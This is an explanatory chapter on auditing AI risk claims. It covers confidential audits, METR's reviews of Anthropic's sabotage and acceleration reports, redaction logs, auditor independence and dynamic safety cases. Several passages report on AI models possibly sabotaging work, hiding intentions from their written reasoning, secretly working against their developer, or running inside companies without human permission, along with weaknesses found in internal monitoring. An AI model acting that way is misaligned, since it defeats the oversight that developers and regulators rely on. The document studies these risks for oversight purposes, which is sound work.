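In the invented cyberattack model, several people might object to publishing the evidence on grounds of misuse, privacy, trade secrets or security. The laboratory report (D-2) may describe the techniques that got volunteers into the practice networks, and criminals could copy them. The police database (D-1) contains victims' names. An insurer's records could settle how much a successful attack costs, but competitors could use them to undercut its prices. A company that let the laboratory copy its defences would not want attackers to read about the gaps in them. Anthropic cites misuse and trade secrets in *An update on independent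 evaluators* (2026), saying that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

When a source is secret, outsiders can see the claim but can't trace it to its evidence. Even if there is a good reason for the secrecy, they can't tell whether the evidence is strong, weak or missing. Someone they trust can read the source for them, but then they have to judge that person's work instead. A confidential audit therefore needs its own record of what the auditor saw, what the auditor could not see, and who could change the auditor's text.

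### The steps of a confidential audit

The auditor and the developer first make a written agreement that lists the documents, systems and staff the auditor may consult, and the grounds on which the developer may remove something from the published findings. Auditors have the most bargaining power at this stage because they can still withdraw without losing months of work.

The auditor then chooses which confidential entries to inspect, sampling them in the same way as public ones. If the developer chose them, an audit that found no problems would show only that some of the developer's files have none. The developer may refuse a request, but the auditor records the refusal.

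During the audit, the auditor logs everything the developer withholds from the public. The log below is for the invented model. The conclusion it refers to is that expected damage with AI exceeds the regulator's limit of $500 million a year.

| Withheld | Reason | Entries affected | What the public gets instead | Can outsiders still check the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' names in the police database | Privacy | C-03 | Yearly totals | Yes |
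| Techniques the volunteers used | Misuse | C-05, C-06 and results calculated from them | Number of networks entered | Partly; they can't judge whether criminals could use the same techniques |
| An insurer's records of recent attacks with AI | Trade secret | C-12 and results calculated from it | The auditor's statement that the average loss is above $21 million | No |

The last column shows which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. To fill it in, the auditor recalculates the result using only what outsiders can see. Without the insurer's records, expected damage could be above or below the limit, so outsiders have to trust the auditor that it is above. The auditor can keep the insurer's figures private and still give the regulator what it needs by publishing only whether the average loss is above or below $21 million, the average loss at which expected damage reaches the limit.

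Finally, the auditor publishes the limits of the audit, including refused requests, the time spent, any payment or conflict of interest, and any changes the developer made to the text.

### METR's reviews from October 2025

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on confidential terms. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft report, its proposed redactions and, later, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team.

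METR responded with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its analysis depended on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers, and sought interviews with employees who had not yet seen them.

METR was able to interview only one employee before publication. The interview revealed no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is weak evidence. If a fifth of the relevant employees knew of a false answer, a randomly chosen interviewee would have an 80 per cent chance of not knowing about it, while the chance that none of fifteen knew would be about 3.5 per cent. The interviewee was also not chosen at random, since Anthropic had asked for volunteers and METR could approach others.

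The written questions were more productive. Anthropic initially answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave signs of bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

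Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how extensive they were, whether the stated reasons were convincing, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified on balance. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

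Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. That worked in this case, but an informal understanding gives an auditor little protection when the findings are damaging.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March. Anthropic had made five redactions to its report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained each in a footnote. METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, and recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. If auditors publish only a review of a corrected draft, readers can't see how many faults the developer would have missed without the audit.

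The May 2026 review, which criticised Anthropic's staff survey, revealed a gap in this system. Anthropic answered more than two dozen written questions, and the report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Because a report with no redactions can still leave out most of its supporting evidence, a redaction log should also list evidence that the developer never included.

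Anthropic had a general veto over publication of the May review, and METR wants to end such vetoes. Anthropic kept the same right over the October 2026 review of its misalignment assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this and reported that Anthropic had made no redactions and that their conclusions had not changed. These disclosures are useful, but readers see them only if the developer allows the review to be published.

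### One statement about four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly robust.

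The report opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. This is more useful than a list of blacked-out passages because readers can learn from it whether the hidden material matters. It is less informative than a full log because METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant, which it called a subjective judgment, and removed some supporting details without telling readers where.

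The companies could not veto the report, which METR calls "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. But they had to approve which of their non-public information METR could use, and until they did, any of them could withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't judge the claims it left out.

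### The assessment of research acceleration

Between August and October 2026, METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and published its assessment in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

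Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

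Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company used that right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The hidden items included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

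Outsiders can check some parts of the assessment better than others. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Readers who don't fully trust either organisation can at least see that the two estimates are close. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check that finding at all.

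Much of the hidden evidence was also ambiguous. METR says it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. An auditor can settle some questions, such as whether a filter was running, by examining the system. In March 2026, for instance, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But when evidence is ambiguous, a second group of experts might disagree with the first about the same files. A single confidential audit can't show how likely that is, so a developer should let at least two auditors examine such evidence separately.

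Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish said that publishing what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

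The argument has some force, since a method for speeding up AI research is dangerous in the same way as a method for breaking into networks. Withholding AI research methods also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, which McCandlish named as another reason. Outsiders can't tell which reason accounts for a particular redaction. Labelling each one "safety", "commercial" or "both" would help, because a regulator might accept safety redactions and challenge commercial ones.

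### The two versions of the August report

METR had also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

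The public sentence therefore reported the central estimate accurately, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

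This finding is good evidence that confidential audits are worthwhile. The public sentence had no redaction to raise suspicion, and nobody could have found the problem without reading both versions. An auditor should therefore compare the wording of public claims with the private record, as well as checking the redactions.

| METR's work | What METR could see | The developer's control | What readers learned about hidden evidence |
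|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one interview | Review before publication | Redactions were small and justified on balance |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Non-public materials and written answers | General veto | No specific redactions, but substantial reliance on non-public evidence |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models and data from four companies | Redactions and silent withdrawal, but no veto | Nothing else important was redacted, except where noted |
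| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | Veto and redactions | Anthropic redacted nothing from the review |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence was redacted |

### Checks inside the company

thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, on the presumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders could not test that presumption, but Anthropic had arranged some checks of its own.

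Anthropic asked a Claude model, Mythos 5, to review the draft section on misalignment. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and that Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

Claude called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also entirely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' safety, although it could have published a less specific account. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic published the review, called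 the criticisms fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

A language model can search a company's records much faster than an outside auditor, but Claude had a conflict of interest, which it stated at the start. Anthropic had trained Claude and written its instructions. The section under review also considered whether Claude models might secretly work against the company, and a model that was doing this could not be trusted to report it. Claude's general approval is therefore weak evidence. Its criticisms are more useful because a person with access can check each one, such as by looking up how often the mechanism failed. An outside auditor could strengthen the review by writing the instructions and giving the same files to another developer's model.

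Anthropic also circulated the report more widely among its staff. Employees can recognise false descriptions of their own work that an outsider might accept. In 2025 Anthropic told METR that its whistleblowing policy covered its risk report, but employees may still hesitate to contradict their employer, especially if they own shares in it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can now require an external review of a risk report. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not done so when the August report came out. This power could make a large difference because it does not depend on the managers whose work the auditor would examine. It would be stronger if the Trust also chose the auditor and approved the redactions.

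### Florida's hurricane auditors

Florida has long audited secret models. Insurers use computer models of hurricane losses to justify their prices, and the companies that build the models keep them as trade secrets. In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models are reliable enough for insurers to use. Section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes sets out the commission's powers.

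The commission publishes detailed standards, and each modelling company submits a public document explaining how its model meets them. The document includes results for a standard set of cases, which outsiders can compare across models. A professional team of specialists in meteorology, engineering, statistics, actuarial science and computer science then visits the company. The team can question the modellers, examine proprietary data and have the staff show them where a documented equation appears in the code.

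The team reports publicly on whether it could verify that the model meets each standard. The commissioners can discuss trade secrets in a closed session, but they vote on the model in public. The public never sees the code but can find out which standards the team applied and whether the model met them.

The main difference between Florida's system and METR's arrangements is that a modelling company in Florida loses business if it refuses access, because insurers cannot rely on an unaccepted model to set their prices. METR, by contrast, needs a developer's permission to do its work. Florida also selects the professional team, and the company under review can't replace it with a more lenient one.

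AI developers could accept similar visits, but auditors would have less to compare their risk models with, because there are no records of AI catastrophes like the records of past storms and insurance claims that hurricane modellers use. There are also no detailed standards for a good AI risk model, even where the law requires developers to report on their risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not yet make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

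This is a good reason to publish more evidence, including evidence whose meaning is disputed, because outside researchers need it to work out what the standards should be. Confidential audits can still be useful in the meantime. For example, METR could compare two versions of a sentence about acceleration without an agreed theory of how AI escapes control.

### Tiered disclosure

Jackson and colleagues recommend combining independent evaluation with tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of the evidence. For the invented model, everyone could see the claims, warrants and redaction log. Vetted researchers could also read the laboratory report with the dangerous techniques removed, so two dangerous pages would not keep the whole document secret. The regulator and the auditor could read everything.

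NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes three tiers into which Anthropic has begun to sort evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. In the third, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices.

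These terms are better for METR than the earlier vetoes. However, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which covers a serious failure, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The need to keep biological details secret may justify redactions, but not control over an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

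Each additional reader also adds some risk of a leak. If every organisation with access had a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, independently of the others, ten of them would together have an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak a year. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, as Florida's team does and METR's employees now do.

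Developers may also keep putting material in the most restricted tier because doing so avoids complaints about leaks. An expiry date for each redaction would help. An estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving in October 2026 may have little commercial value two years later, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely. The log's rules could require a developer to publish expired material or give a fresh reason for withholding it.

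### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. It relies on donations, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It does use free access and tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) from developers, including for research and engineering. A developer could withdraw the tokens, but METR's dependence on access is more serious, because it could not do these assessments without that access.

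The November assessment shows how this dependence can affect an audit. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team also discussed a job with Anthropic during the relevant period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell what the cancelled check would have found.

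Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than a paid contractor would, but its staff are harder to call operationally independent while they work in Anthropic's offices and on its computers, with access the company granted.

It can still be reasonable to let developers choose their evaluators. Few organisations can assess the most advanced AI, and voluntary agreements can start before legislators have passed a law or a regulator has hired staff. An evaluator on good terms with a developer can also get candid answers that an inspector might not. METR's record gives this view some support. Although Anthropic had selected it for two reviews, METR called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate and its public account of acceleration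 an understatement.

The case against depends less on METR's honesty than on a developer's ability to choose among many auditors. Suppose auditors endorse 90 per cent of sound safety claims and mistakenly endorse 20 per cent of unsound ones. A reader who initially gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being sound should become 82 per cent confident in it after one endorsement. Now suppose the developer privately consults three auditors and publishes only one favourable review. If the auditors err independently, at least one of them will endorse an unsound claim 49 per cent of the time. The published review should then make the reader only 67 per cent confident, even if the auditor who wrote it acted honestly.

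Vetoes and silent withdrawals make this kind of selection possible, and readers can't correct for it unless they know how many audits took place. A public list of audits, with each entry made before the audit begins, would give readers that number without revealing any secrets. Readers could also see which audits ended without a report and ask why.

Paying auditors through a levy on all developers would remove the direct financial tie, but a developer that still chose its own auditor could reward a lenient one with more work. Who chooses the auditor therefore matters more than where the money comes from. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and rotate them every few years, although each rotation would lose some of the auditor's knowledge of the company. Without such a regulator, a developer could let a body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the auditor and promise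 in advance not to veto the findings.

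## Correcting the model and keeping its record current

After an audit, the modellers have to decide which findings to deal with first. They can grade each finding by whether correcting it would change the decision, a number in the results, or only the record. This grading differs from METR's ratings of evidence and reasoning, because a badly supported claim may have no effect on the decision.

The modellers assign the grades by rerunning the model with one correction at a time. The table shows the results for five findings about the invented cyberattack model, with the regulator's limit still at $500 million a year.

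| Finding | Correction | Expected damage with this correction alone | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-03 cites the wrong table of the police database | Fix the reference | $960 million | Record |
| The baseline includes attacks that used AI | Lower the baseline from $200 million to $160 million | $768 million | Number |
| Success at step 1 makes success at step 2 more likely | Use 0.33 instead of 0.24 for passing both | $1.32 billion | Number |
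| C-04 has no support for a rise to 8 attempts | Return to 5 attempts | $600 million | Number |
| C-12 has no evidence about damage per success | Try $10 million to $160 million | $240 million to $3.84 billion | Decision |

C-12 again comes first, because it is the only finding that could reverse the decision by itself. The findings also have to be regraded if the regulator changes the limit. With a limit of $1 billion, the correction for linked steps would reverse the decision too.

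### Corrections that cancel

The modellers then rerun the model with both corrections. The baseline correction multiplies expected damage by 0.8, and the correction for linked steps multiplies it by 0.33/0.24, or 1.375. Expected damage is now $960 million × 0.8 × 1.375 = $1.056 billion.

The new total is only 10 per cent above the original because one error had made the result 25 per cent too high and the other had made it 27 per cent too low. A reader who saw only the two totals would wrongly think the model had been nearly right. The ratio of damage with AI to damage without it shows the problem better, rising from 4.8 to 6.6. The modellers should therefore publish the effect of each correction as well as the total.

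Adding the correction to C-04 shows why the order of the work matters.

| Corrections made | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline and linked steps | $1.056 billion |
| Attempts and linked steps | $825 million |
| Baseline and attempts | $480 million |
| All three | $660 million |

Correcting both the baseline and the attempts brings expected damage below the limit, although neither correction does so alone. Correcting the linked steps as well brings it back above the limit. A team that made the two easy corrections and left the harder one for next year would wrongly tell the regulator that the AI system was under the limit, despite knowing that the third correction was still needed.

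Ten corrections give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can run quickly for a model this simple. The shortcut of multiplying the separate effects works here only because each correction changes a different factor. Where corrections interact, the modellers have to rerun the model. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC similarly tells nuclear plant owners to consider the cumulative effect of plant changes and model improvements that they have not yet included in an update.

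### Closing a finding

Nuclear peer reviewers record problems as "facts and observations". A 2017 draft of the industry's review guide calls for the whole team to agree on each finding but allows members to dissent. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff commented on the draft that the final report must include any dissent.

For years, the peer-review system was better at recording findings than closing them. The ASME/ANS standard requires a peer review but does not require the owner to resolve the reviewers' findings. NRC (2014) noted that there was no explicit guidance on closing findings, because existing guidance covered how owners used peer reviews to support applications.

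NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Expectations for an Industry Facts and Observations* (2017) calls for a team that did not work on the risk assessment to examine each correction and decide whether the model now meets the requirement it had failed. The team also checks any new assumptions behind the correction, and the finding stays open if one of them is inappropriate. Finally, the team confirms that the owner has put the correction into the model. Without this last check, the modellers in the invented example might enter 0.33 in the register while their simulation went on multiplying 0.6 by 0.4.

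When a finding concerns missing documentation, the owner only has to supply the write-up if the original reviewers could tell that the work itself was sound. Otherwise, the owner has to fix both the analysis and the write-up. In the comments on the industry draft, the Commission's staff warned that many reviewers fill gaps in the documentation with their own assumptions. Those may be wrong, and even correct ones leave later users with a vague record. An auditor of an AI risk model should therefore see the missing material before grading a finding "record only".

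If a plant owner corrects a finding with a new method or a substantial upgrade to the model, NRC requires reviewers to examine the new part before the team can close the finding. Under this rule, the cyberattack modellers could close the finding about the baseline soon after replacing a number. The finding about linked steps would probably stay open longer, because correcting it means adding a variable for the AI's strength. The $768 million figure could therefore be ready months before the $1.056 billion one. Plant owners with open findings have to describe those relevant to their application and explain how they affect the results. The modellers could do the same by publishing the $768 million figure with a note that correcting an open finding would raise it by 37.5 per cent.

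### Correcting a published report

Changing a figure in the register is not enough once people have used it. The IPCC adopted a procedure for such cases in May 2011, after the error about Himalayan glaciers, and amended it in 2013. IPCC (2011) limits corrections to errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. The procedure does not cover later research or differences of interpretation, and IPCC (2024) repeats this limit.

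Under the IPCC's *Error Protocol*, anyone can report an error by giving its chapter, page and line. The Secretariat enters the report in an internal tracking system. The current leaders of the relevant working group decide whether to act, and consult the chapter's authors. If the authors agree that there is an error and have the expertise to correct it, they write the correction.

If the authors disagree, a small group that includes people from outside the chapter examines the text. If that does not settle the matter, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who did not help draft the text. The protocol allows two months to appoint each group and two months for each to respond, so a fully disputed claim can take eight months before anyone drafts a correction. If the two sides still disagree, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", where it describes the claimed error and explains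 that nobody can resolve it before the next assessment.

Before posting a correction, the working group's leaders also check whether it affects the summaries that draw on the chapter. In the glacier case, part of the faulty paragraph had reached the technical summary. With a register, modellers can find which of the model's own results are affected by following the links forward from the corrected entry. They also need a list of outside users, or they will face the kind of search that took NRC staff six weeks in 1978.

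AI risk modellers would benefit from copying the IPCC's distinction between a figure that was wrong when published and one that has since gone out of date. An avoidable error is a reason to look for similar errors by the same people or the same method, whereas an outdated figure may come from good work. The contested erratum is also worth copying, because readers learn about a dispute without having to wait for agreement. The IPCC's timetable is less suitable, because the IPCC can leave new research for its next assessment, but a model of AI risk may be badly out of date before an eight-month dispute ends.

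### When an entry goes out of date

An entry is out of date when the world has changed enough that its source no longer supports its claim. The register may still report the source accurately, so rechecking the warrant is more likely to reveal the problem than rechecking the citation. The warrant for C-06 is that criminals can obtain an AI system as capable as the one in the laboratory test. If they can now obtain a much better one, the 0.6 no longer describes current attackers.

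The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence, rather than fixed dates alone, should prompt updates to a risk model. They did not agree on how often to update. A team that follows only the calendar may update too little when things change quickly and waste effort when they don't. The paper's examples of triggers are a significantly more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new capability evaluation and the failure of a core assumption.

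A saturated benchmark should be another trigger. A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems solve nearly all of its tasks, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Murray and colleagues' method reads a parameter off a curve that ends at the benchmark's hardest task. Every system that can solve that task gets the same value, so the estimated risk stops rising even if the systems keep improving.

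Triggers work only if people can tell when one has occurred. People may disagree about whether a system counts as "a more capable model", so the modellers should write a test for it in advance. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Test | Entries to review |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | A public system completes tasks twice as long as the laboratory's system could | C-06, C-08 and results calculated from them |
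| New kind of attack | Police report an attack that does not fit the model's three steps | The choice of steps, C-12 |
| Saturated benchmark | The best systems solve over 90 per cent of the tasks | Every value estimated from that benchmark |
| Failed assumption | Evidence contradicts a condition in a warrant | The entry with that warrant and everything calculated from it |

Each trigger also needs a named person to watch for it. Jackson and colleagues suggest looking for warnings in incident databases, threat intelligence and logs of how attackers use AI models. AI developers hold the logs, so an outside modeller may never see the evidence that an assumption has failed. Workshop participants also worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

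An entry about AI capability can go out of date within months. METR has found that AI time horizons double every few months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an 11-month-old entry is about three doublings behind, and current models can handle tasks roughly eight times as long as the entry states.

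The number of doublings helps modellers judge how urgently an entry needs review, but they should not use it to multiply the entry. The risk here is not eight times as high, because the chance of step 1 is already 0.6 and cannot even double. The modellers should count from the date of the test, not the date of the entry. If the laboratory ran its test in January and the modellers entered the result in March, the evidence is 11 months old in December, although the entry is nine months old.

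Fixed review dates are still useful as a backstop, because a trigger fails if nobody notices it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly reviews of the capability entries, and by a factor of about ten between yearly reviews. Entries about matters that change more slowly, such as the rules on how victims report attacks, can wait for the yearly review or for a change in the law.

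### Dynamic safety cases

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI risk modelling has to be iterative, updated with new evaluations, incidents and red-teaming results. A dynamic safety case applies the same idea to a developer's safety argument. Engineers link each claim to an indicator they monitor while the system is in use, and set a value at which the claim needs review.

If a developer claims that its filters check every conversation, a suitable indicator is the number of conversations the filters checked divided by the number the company billed or paid for. This ratio should stay at 1. Daily monitoring of it might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters within days.

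Adding indicators can make monitoring less effective because each one can raise false alarms. If a team monitors 40 indicators and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, the team can expect about 21 false alarms a year. After investigating that many, people may be slower to investigate the next alarm. Engineers can limit false alarms by monitoring only the claims that would change the decision if they proved false.

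Software can also update the numbers, and it can keep up with changing evidence better than people can, but an unreviewed update can carry an error through everything calculated from it. Suppose the invented model takes the number of attempts per group from a security company's data feed. The company then starts counting repeated attempts on the same victim as one, and the figure falls from 8 to 4 although criminals are as active as before. Expected damage falls to $480 million, and a safety case linked to the model now shows that the risk is below the limit. The correct response would have been to raise the chance of success per attempt, because each "attempt" now includes several tries.

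Software that collects news about attacks may also raise the estimate each time another article repeats the same report.

Software can recalculate results and draft changes, but it is safer to have a person approve any new value that comes from a source. The reviewer checks that the source still measures what the entry says it does. If reviewers examine only surprising changes, they will miss wrong values that match their expectations, so they should also check a random sample of the unsurprising ones.

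Engineers can let software mark a claim as unsupported as soon as an indicator crosses its limit, but require a person to mark it as supported again. False alarms would then delay the developer, but a faulty data feed could not lead the software to mark a dangerous system as safe.
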